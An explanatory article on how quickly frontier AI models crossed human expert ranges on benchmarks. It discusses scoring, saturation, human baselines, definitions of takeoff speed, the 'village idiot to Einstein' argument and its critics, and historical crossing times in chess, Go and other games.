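# How quickly frontier AI models crossed the human expert range on benchmarks, 2023–2025

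## Benchmarks, human baselines and takeoff speed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most of those released since 2023 are large language models, which take in and produce text. Between 2023 and 2025, their scores on many demanding tests rose from novice to expert level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Leading systems could not do these things reliably when ChatGPT launched three years earlier.

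According to an old argument, the gap between an average person and a top expert is small, so machines will cross it almost at once and keep going. This section covers how quickly frontier models crossed that gap on benchmarks, and whether their speed tells us how fast AI will go on to exceed people. Checking the argument against the record requires care about what a test score measures and what people mean when they call AI progress fast.

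### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models with each other and sometimes with people. Many are multiple-choice tests. Two of the best known are MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithfully models report their own reasoning, took its questions from both. Each question has four possible answers, and a model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the answer key.

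On a four-option test, a model that picks at random will get about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 25% shows no ability. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% corresponds to a *k* of only 20%, and a score of 70% to a *k* of 60%. This is a simplification, since a model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of answering correctly without knowing the answer.

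Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach on a benchmark. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts the faults into ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading errors, such as an automatic grader accepting "4" but rejecting "$4.00". *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In its sample of virology questions, 57% did, most commonly because the answer key was wrong. If a model with perfect knowledge lost a mark on every faulty question, it would score about 93.5% on MMLU. The real maximum is probably a little higher, because a model can still give the answer in the key to a badly worded question. When models match wrong answer keys, *Are We Done with MMLU?* treats this as possible evidence that they memorised the questions during training.

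Even benchmarks written by experts can contain errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted.

Between the floor and the ceiling, scores rise unevenly with ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the scores of around 200 AI models on about 40 benchmarks. They gave each AI model one number for capability, which they acknowledge is a crude summary, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for slope. The curve that links capability to score is S-shaped. It is flat while the AI model is far too weak for the test, steep when the two are roughly matched, and flat again once the AI model is far too strong for it. If the questions in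 a benchmark are all about equally hard, the steep part is short, and AI models will pass through it quickly even when their underlying ability is growing at a constant rate. Some of the speed in a fast rise from novice to expert scores may therefore come from how the test was built.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that luck alone would produce. If *R* is the result, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.6 standard errors. The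 paper notes a weakness of the index, which is that it is also high when all the top models have the same low score.

GPQA Diamond is clearly saturated. The three highest results in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. One question is worth half a percentage point, so about two questions separate first place from third. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also describes GPQA and many other classic tests of reasoning in science, mathematics and coding as saturated.

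### Human baselines, percentiles and ratings

A human baseline is the score of a specific group of people on a benchmark. The human range is the gap between a lower baseline and a higher one, and the crossing time is how long models take to get from one to the other. Artificial Analysis reports that on GPQA, the larger set from which the Diamond questions come, experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts who could search the web scored 34%. By the guessing formula above, the experts could answer about 53% of the questions and the non-experts about 12%. The lower baseline is only nine points above chance, so a model can reach it with very little knowledge of science.

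The date on which the crossing starts depends on who counts as the lower group. Choosing average people instead of skilled people with a search engine, for example, would change that date. Often nobody has tested any humans on the benchmark at all. Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out of their definition of saturation partly because baselines are frequently missing or measured inconsistently. They also point out that a benchmark can still separate models after the best ones have passed the human level. On a test where experts score 65%, models that beat them can still differ widely in score.

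Percentage scores and percentiles are easy to mix up when comparing models with people. A percentage score is the share of tasks done correctly. A percentile is the share of a reference group that scored lower, so it depends on who else took the test. Suppose exam candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that improves from 60% to 70% moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Improving from 80% to 90% is also a 10-point gain, but it moves the model only from about the 98th percentile to just under the 99.9th. Steady progress in percentage points therefore looks like a rapid rise in percentiles while the model passes through the middle of the range, where most candidates score, and then seems to stall.

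A rating, like those used in chess, predicts how often one contestant will finish ahead of another. It has no floor set by random guessing and no fixed maximum, so it is better suited to tracking a contestant who keeps improving. However, a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of competitors, and it does not measure what share of problems anyone solved.

### Reasoning models and test-time compute

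Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Each time it predicts wrongly, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very good at following instructions. Developers then refine it in post-training, typically with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer.

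Reasoning training adds another round of reinforcement learning, this time on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, and training rewards those that end in a correct answer, making the steps that led there more likely in future. A model trained this way, called a reasoning model, writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

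The same report gives the example of a riddle about something dark as night that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained each line to fit, including the claim that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. For most of the past decade, gains came mainly from larger training runs, but that began to change in late 2024. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stopped accepting new material on 5 December 2024, but before it came out in January, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note about o3, a new OpenAI model. On some tests of programming, abstract reasoning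 and science, o3 had outperformed many human experts, though not all. Bengio took the results as a sign that using more computation on each problem might overcome earlier limits, but would make models more expensive to use.

One model can now have several scores on the same benchmark, which complicates the record. For example, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra twice near the top of its GPQA Diamond table, at different settings. The date a model passed a human baseline may therefore depend on how much computation the tester paid for.

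### Two meanings of takeoff

Takeoff is the passage of AI from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He measured from when a machine reaches general human-level intelligence to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that Bostrom models the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of doing so). He expected effort to surge once machines could contribute to their own improvement and thought difficulty would probably fall, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely.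 *Superintelligence 6* finds this argument unconvincing.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test of takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than two decades. A slow takeoff would also fit the historical pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the data for the earlier one are very sparse.

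The same events can count as a slow takeoff under one definition and a fast one under the other. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until late. For example, suppose machines take thirty years to go from human level to vast superintelligence, which is slow by Bostrom's definition, and cost too much for wide use during most of that time. When deployment begins, the rest of the economy produces 100 units a year, while AI produces 0.06 units and multiplies its output by five annually. AI output reaches 0.3, 1.5, 7.5 and 37.5 units over the next four years, and 187.5 the year after. Total output therefore rises from about 100 to 137.5 units in four years, then more than doubles to 287.5 in the fifth. No four-year doubling came before this one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's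 test.

Whether the takeoff counts as slow depends on the growth rate. One commenter on the post works through the case in which AI output triples each year. Once ordinary human growth is included, total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow. The commenter also expects people and machines working together to produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would bring economic growth forward. Another commenter thinks that effect is small enough to ignore and gives this as a main reason for disagreeing.

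The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have shifted since Bostrom wrote. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a classic "fast" view in which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating AI research. In the "slow" view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Below, fast takeoff means days to months and slow takeoff means years or more, unless the economic test is specified. Cotra also considers both of Bostrom's end points hard to define. Benchmarks do not settle where the first end point lies, since current models can match experts on a difficult exam and still fail at some basic tasks.

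### Speed and continuity

How fast a takeoff is and whether it contains jumps are separate questions. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* draws on the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past trends suggested. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test has been rising by five points a year and a new model adds thirty at once, the jump is worth six years. A takeoff is discontinuous if it contains such jumps on the way to powerful AI, and continuous if development stays roughly in line with the extrapolated trend.

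Some readers objected to Barnett's choice of word, since a curve can be continuous and still extremely steep. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares such a curve to the face of Everest, which has no gaps but which nobody would want to ski down. He was reviewing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no sudden break. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would start contributing to AI development earlier.

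Scores can cross the human range quickly with or without a discontinuity. One release might jump from below the lower baseline to above the higher one after years of small gains, which would be a discontinuity. Or scores might have been climbing steeply all along, so that the crossing took only months but anyone who extended the trend line would have predicted it.

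## The argument that the human range is narrow

Long before large language models existed, people expected AI to pass quickly through the human range. The best-known source of this idea is a chart that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, used in lectures and published in a 2008 blog post, *My Childhood Role Model*. Readers have drawn several claims from it, not all of them about speed.

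### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky begins with what he considers the everyday view of intelligence, a horizontal line with "village idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other. His own chart uses a much longer line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two close together. He contrasts this with a scale that the researcher Carl Shulman had noticed some academics using, which spaces mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein evenly. None of the charts has units or dates.

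Yudkowsky's chart of intelligence puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side because of their shared brain anatomy. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky compares any genetic differences between them to engine tweaks. He is measuring the distance between brain designs, and by that measure a chimpanzee is much further from either human than they are from each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a 2006 conference and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

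Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, according to Brundage's summary in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Bostrom writes that from a less parochial viewpoint, a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth). He argues that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving it until it is much smarter than any human.

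### Three claims that people run together

The chart can support three claims:

- **Room above:** minds far more intelligent than any human are possible.
- **Narrow spread:** the differences among humans are small compared with the distance below them.
- **Quick crossing:** AI development will take little time to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

Yudkowsky argues in his post that there is room above the human range and that the range is narrow, but he does not discuss how long developers will take to cross it. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, describes the claim that AI will cross the range quickly as a further step that people sometimes add to the argument. Scott Alexander added this step in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He wrote that if AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, then for all we know it could match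 an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

It is easy to confuse the claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level with the claim that the human range is narrow, but the first could be true and the second false. The essay *plenty of room above us* makes both claims in one paragraph. It argues that human intelligence is not a natural plateau, because accidents such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal set its limits, and then adds that the gap between the village idiot and a mouse dwarfs the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses a made-up scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. Even if that scale continued to a million, leaving plenty of room above Einstein, he would be 140 points above the village idiot, and the village idiot only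 50 above a rat. At a steady two points a year, machines would take 25 years to get from rat to village idiot and another 70 to reach Einstein.

It also matters whether "quick" is relative or absolute. If machines took seventy years to reach the level of the village idiot and ten more to go far beyond Einstein, Bostrom's prediction would be correct, but Alexander's claim of an overnight crossing would be badly wrong. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, but maintained that it was a small part of the total distance AI would cover.

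### From a shared design to similar ability

As a forecast about AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Human brains share one design.
2. Only small changes in design therefore separate average people from the best.
3. Machines therefore need little development effort to get from one level to the other.
4. They will therefore do it in little time.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets out a similar chain before rejecting it.

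Even Grace accepts that human brains are very similar. In another essay, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that humans "all share the same brain architecture". Differences between species are much easier to see. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a flattened human cerebral cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper. A chimpanzee's would cover one sheet, a monkey's would cover a postcard, and a rat's would cover a stamp.

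Brain volume varies a good deal among people, however. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The spread within that sample is 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between its smallest brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. Defenders can reply that volume is a poor guide to design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and general cognitive ability at about 0.3, which means size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ability (0.3 squared). He thinks better cognitive algorithms, not extra volume, probably explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

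The bigger problem is that two brains of similar design may differ greatly in what they can do. Anna Salamon raised this in 2008 in the comments on the Overcoming Bias post. She distinguished between measuring minds by the design effort needed to build them and by what they can accomplish. She thought it obvious that chimps are much further from humans in design than humans are from each other, since the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve, but she thought this was less clear for accomplishment.

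AI Impacts lists evidence that accomplishments vary widely. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. Programmers reportedly also differ by a factor of ten, though people dispute this. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All of these people were good enough to enter their field, so the spread across the whole population is probably larger. AI Impacts cautions that the differences may partly reflect training or non-cognitive skills.

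Yudkowsky's reply to Salamon was "Fair point", although he doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as the commenters seemed to think. He gave three reasons for not measuring intelligence by accomplishments:

- **The choice of scale can create the gap.** If the measure is how many times someone has invented general relativity, Einstein will be infinitely far ahead of nearly everyone. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a scale that was natural from a non-human perspective, such as a chimpanzee's, would favour Einstein so heavily.
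- **Accomplishments depend on circumstances.** If one of two identical Einsteins spends his life in an asylum and the other is free to do physics, their records will look very different.
- **Societies sort people into roles.** Suppose a virus killed enough high-IQ people to shift the whole distribution down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists. Some would be people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's, but who had grown up being treated as bright and had trained accordingly.

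Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in output when a job has many steps. If research takes eight steps and one scientist is a third better than another at each, that scientist could produce about ten times as much, since 1.33 to the eighth power is roughly 10. Shockley's result is therefore compatible with a narrow spread in underlying ability.

These replies make the chart more plausible as a picture of brains, but they give less support to the forecast. Benchmarks, contests and exams measure what people and machines accomplish. If small differences between brains produce large differences in accomplishment, average and top scores may be far apart. Another Overcoming Bias commenter suspected that the gap is especially large in deliberate reasoning. Nearly everyone learns a native language, recognises objects and understands other people's motives without formal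 teaching. Einstein and the village idiot share those abilities, but may differ greatly in their capacity for sustained analysis, which most difficult tests require.

Some critics question whether a single scale of intelligence makes sense. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) notes that engineers can define precision in machining by the tolerance of the parts they make, and complains that Bostrom's book offers no comparable definition of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues against ranking all minds on one line. It holds that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assumptions about other abilities. One of the 2008 commenters defended the single scale by asking for a better way to describe how effectively a system can steer its environment,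 and argued that any really intelligent system should adapt to many environments. A single benchmark mostly avoids the problem because its scoring rule supplies the scale, but the problem still applies when someone uses that benchmark to estimate how quickly AI crosses the human range in general.

### From small differences to little effort

Grace's main objection is that even if the best human brains differ only slightly from average ones, we would not know from this how hard it is for developers to move a machine from average to excellent. The smartest people's brains may have the same design as everyone else's, with fewer faults.

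Grace illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can drive at hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A broken car may need only an afternoon of repairs to match the fastest, because it already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. A car being built from scratch could take two centuries to get from two miles per hour to the same speed. Its builder would therefore be wrong to conclude, from how similar the cars in the yard are, that it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

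Harmful mutations could produce this kind of variation in human intelligence. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. The number in the population settles where the two processes balance, which depends on the mutation rate, the harm an average mutation does and how strongly selection favours intelligence. None of these factors depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain. We should therefore expect people to vary in intelligence whether designing one is easy or nearly impossible, so the variation is only weak evidence of how hard it is.

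Grace also applies the original argument to an extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet when machines surpassed the abilities of a dead person long ago, nobody concluded that they would soon surpass living people.

The mutation objection undermines the argument that progress should be easy because human brains are similar, but it gives no independent reason to expect slow progress. Grace allows that the spread in intelligence among people would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

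Defenders have a better answer if some of the variation comes from things developers can easily add. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a 2021 discussion, Shulman agrees that harmful mutations probably account for some of the genetic variation in cognitive ability. But he also lists brain volume, curiosity, the length of childhood and the motivation to pursue long chains of thought. He leans towards comparing these to an AI model's size, the amount of experience it gets and the rewards used in training, though he says the evidence does not cleanly establish this. On that view, a weak AI model might have nearly the same design as a strong one and need mainly more computation and training. Whether this is true depends on how AI models work, which is hard to learn from comparing human brains. Yudkowsky himself suggests, in the Read the Sequences essay, that two AI designs might have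 less in common than a person and a petunia.

Yudkowsky also uses evolution to argue for easy progress. He notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down sharply. He also argues that, with roughly four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees, humans get more than four times the real-world return on their intelligence. This is evidence that intelligence did not become prohibitively hard to improve on the way to the human level. It is less informative about the spread among living people because it compares species. The improvements that are easy for natural selection may also differ from those that are easy for engineers.

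### Alexander's attempts to explain slow progress

Alexander had found the narrow-range argument convincing, but AI Impacts' data troubled him because machines had taken decades to get from mediocre to top human play in games such as chess. In a 2017 post, he considered four ways to reconcile the argument with the data.

Alexander's first candidate is mutational load, the mutation explanation above. He generally likes explanations of this kind, but thought this one left too much unexplained. Mutations could explain why people differ, but he could not see why those differences would look large next to the gap between an average person and a mouse.

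Perhaps the brain is powerful at the tasks it evolved for but can apply that power to chess only indirectly. Alexander compares this to an expensive gaming computer locked so that it runs only Minecraft. A girl who needs a calculator builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages only a couple of operations per second. Bad chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while experts have found how to use more of the brain's power. The bottom of the human range in chess would then be close to the worst possible play, and machines would have to cross nearly the whole scale. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which relies on seeing objects and coordinating movement, as brains evolved to do. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had still been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers.

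A machine may be superhuman at some parts of a task and far worse than people at others, so its overall performance falls in the human range. Self-driving cars, for instance, had quick reflexes and did not get lost, but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. Alexander thought this was certainly part of the explanation, but he still found it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses would so often average out to within the human range.

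Humans may be so much more intelligent than other animals that even the variation among humans is large. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI developers took five years to get from zero to chimp level and continued at the same four points a year, they would reach the village idiot after another seven and a half years and Einstein 37 and a half years after that. Alexander compares humans to whales, whose absolute differences in size are greater than those across most of the rest of the animal kingdom.

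He thought the last explanation fitted the data best, but found it shocking and was not sure it was true. Real measurements do not settle the matter, because the result depends on whether the gaps are compared as ratios or as differences. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimps is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the gap between chimps and humans is larger as a difference (five units versus two).

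A wide human range would not necessarily make AI safer or slow its later progress. Alexander reasons that if evolution raised humans so far above chimps in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the right design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. Machines might then take a long time to cross the human range but advance quickly after that. Alexander acknowledges that AI progress up to 2017 had not looked like this, since improving a chess engine or a self-driving car still took a lot of work.

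### From effort to time

The last step of the argument assumes that a small amount of development effort takes a short time, which is true only if effort continues at a steady rate. Yudkowsky makes a related distinction about Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He argues that the trend shows how quickly engineers moved along a difficulty curve, which is itself hard to observe, and that faster engineers would have produced a faster trend.

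Investment in AI has not been steady. In the 2021 discussion, Shulman notes that DeepMind enormously increased spending on Go software, and he predicts continued rapid growth in the use of AI chips. Such growth shortens the time AI takes to cross the human range, however wide that range is.

If the effort going into AI is growing fast, a short crossing is weak evidence that the human range is narrow. Suppose that crossing the range takes ten years of work at today's rate, and that the rate doubles every year. If today's rate is one unit a year, the total effort after *t* years is (2^*t* − 1)/ln 2, which reaches 10 units after about three years. A range ten times as wide would need 100 units and take about six years to cross, only twice as long.

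Money is also an imperfect measure of effort. Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence that a technology's funding is strongly related to its rate of progress. If the relationship is weak, rising budgets may shorten the time needed to cross the human range by less than this calculation suggests.

Defenders can answer that their argument doesn't depend on steady effort. If the range is narrow, growing investment will make machines cross it even sooner, as will AI that does AI research. This is a reasonable case for expecting a quick crossing, but much of the speed would then come from investment and automation. AI Impacts suggests that the width of the human range relative to the distance below it should remain informative even if AI starts improving itself. But comparing the two by calendar time would be misleading. When effort doubles every year, the latest three years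 account for seven-eighths of all the effort so far, so a three-year crossing could take most of the work despite being a small part of AI's history.

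## What a crossing time is, and how long crossings took before 2023

For a given test, let *F*(*t*) be the highest score achieved by any model released by date *t*, and let *L* and *U* be the lower and upper human baselines. The crossing time is the time from the first date *F* is at or above *L* to the first date it is at or above *U*. *F* never falls, because it includes the scores of all earlier models. The models that start and finish a crossing may come from different developers.

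### Errors in the dates

Developers release models at intervals, so *F* rises in steps. Suppose the best model in January 2023 scores just below *L*, and the next one, released that July, scores above it. A model released in September 2024 falls just short of *U*, and one released that December passes it. By the definition, the crossing took 17 months. But developers may have become able to reach *L* any time between January and July 2023, and *U* any time between September and December 2024. The underlying progress therefore took between 14 and 23 months.

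An error of a few months hardly matters when a crossing takes decades, but it can be a large fraction of a crossing that takes a year. If one release scores below *L* and the next scores above *U*, the crossing time is zero by definition, and we know only that the underlying progress took no longer than the gap between the two releases.

The start of a crossing can also be missing. If a model already scores above *L* when researchers publish a test, the time from publication to *U* is only a minimum for the crossing time. Researchers can sometimes recover the start by running older models on the new test, if those models are still available.

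We can't calculate a crossing time for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye, because nobody recorded when machines passed an untrained person. According to Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first automated system appeared in 1996 and was already close to specialists. It caught 88.4% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy ones, while 14 ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's algorithms matched a group of eight ophthalmologists in late 2016. Johnson describes this last stretch as taking about ten years, but 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart.

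### Why steady progress can look sudden

Exam designers often use a logistic model of test scores, in which a test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and the slope *a* controls how sharply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the model to AI, with AI systems as the test-takers and tasks such as video games as the questions. Ho and colleagues use the same curve for scores on whole benchmarks.

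The quantity *a*(θ − *b*) is the log-odds of success, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With guessing on a four-option test, the expected score becomes 1/4 + 3/4 × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Suppose ability grows at a constant rate that adds 2 units of log-odds every year:

| Year | Log-odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 25.2% |
| 1 | −4 | 26.3% |
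| 2 | −2 | 33.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 91.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 98.7% |

Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but the score rises by about one point in the first year, by nearly 29 points in each of the third and fourth years, and by less than 8 in the fifth. The scores alone would suggest a long failure, then a breakthrough and a plateau.

Suppose the lower baseline on this test is 34% and the upper one is 81%. Removing the effect of guessing turns these into (34 − 25)/75 = 12% and (81 − 25)/75 = 74.7%. The corresponding log-odds are −1.99 and 1.08, about 3.1 units apart. At 2 units a year, models cross the gap in about 18 months.

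Small errors in the lower baseline can change this result considerably. If the true lower baseline were 28% instead of 34%, the crossing would take about seven months longer. The same six-point difference in the middle of the scale, between 60% and 66%, corresponds to only about two months.

The slope affects how abrupt the rise looks, but not necessarily how long the crossing takes. For two fixed scores, such as 34% and 81%, a steeper test gives a shorter crossing. But if the baselines are the scores of two groups of people, a steeper test also pushes those scores further apart. The two effects cancel out if people and models differ along a single scale of ability. The crossing time is then the difference in ability between the groups divided by the yearly growth in the models' ability, and it should be the same on every test.

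Real tests don't, partly because models have several abilities that don't line up with people's. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human groups to Ho and colleagues' scale but left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, all eight of which were easy for people but hard for AI.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on their scale. Individual benchmarks still often saturated within months. The researchers warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession may wrongly suggest that progress is accelerating, because the slopes and relative difficulties of the tests are unknown.

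### Chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft

AI Impacts (2020) collected crossing times for five tasks, four of them games. The table gives the human baselines and the dates machines reached them.

| Task | Lower baseline | Upper baseline | Start and end | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, rated 800 | Highest human rating | 1957–2006 | About 49 years (40 if it ends with Deep Blue) |
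| Go | Beginner | Top-ranked player | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | World champion | Between 1956 and 1961–1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| StarCraft | Someone who recently learned the game | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Median of five untrained people | Better of two trained annotators | 2012–2015 | 3 years |

The crossing time for chess depends on which event counts as the end. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the starting date. But winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902. Kasparov's rating at the time was 2851, and the highest any human had achieved by 2020 was 2882. The starting date is less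 certain, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and another graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in around 1950.

AI took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range in Go. The exact start is unknown. The first Go program dates from 1968, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) shows only that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The crossing ended in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

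The last part of the Go crossing was much faster. Scott Alexander recounts on Slate Star Codex that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old child, who played with an 11-stone handicap. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. If professionals were the lower baseline, Go would be a very quick crossing.

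AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its own data as somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956, but its strength is unclear. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook had therefore come close to the best human player without clearly surpassing him.

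The StarCraft figure of twenty years has the weakest basis. Korzekwa (2020) relies on private conversations with bot programmers, who thought a bot without access to hidden information could beat a new player at the original StarCraft as early as 1998. The end point is a 2018 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar at a different game, StarCraft II. Its opponent, MaNa, seems to have ranked 13th that year, so the upper baseline is lower than in chess or Go. The comparison also depends on how quickly the program may issue commands. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016, about two years before the win.

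Other games broadly fit the same pattern. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* puts the crossing in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, at 18 years, from Loki, a program that played better than average in 1997, to Cepheus, which was effectively unbeatable in 2015. The crossing would be longer if measured from beginner level. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) puts the crossing in backgammon at about two decades.

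### Whether games are a fair sample

Games are easy to study because players have ratings and programs can compete against people. Grace points out that chess, Go, backgammon and poker programs use different algorithms, but the underlying problems are similar enough that the four games could all be exceptions. She knew of few clear cases in which machines crossed the human range in years rather than decades, and most were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

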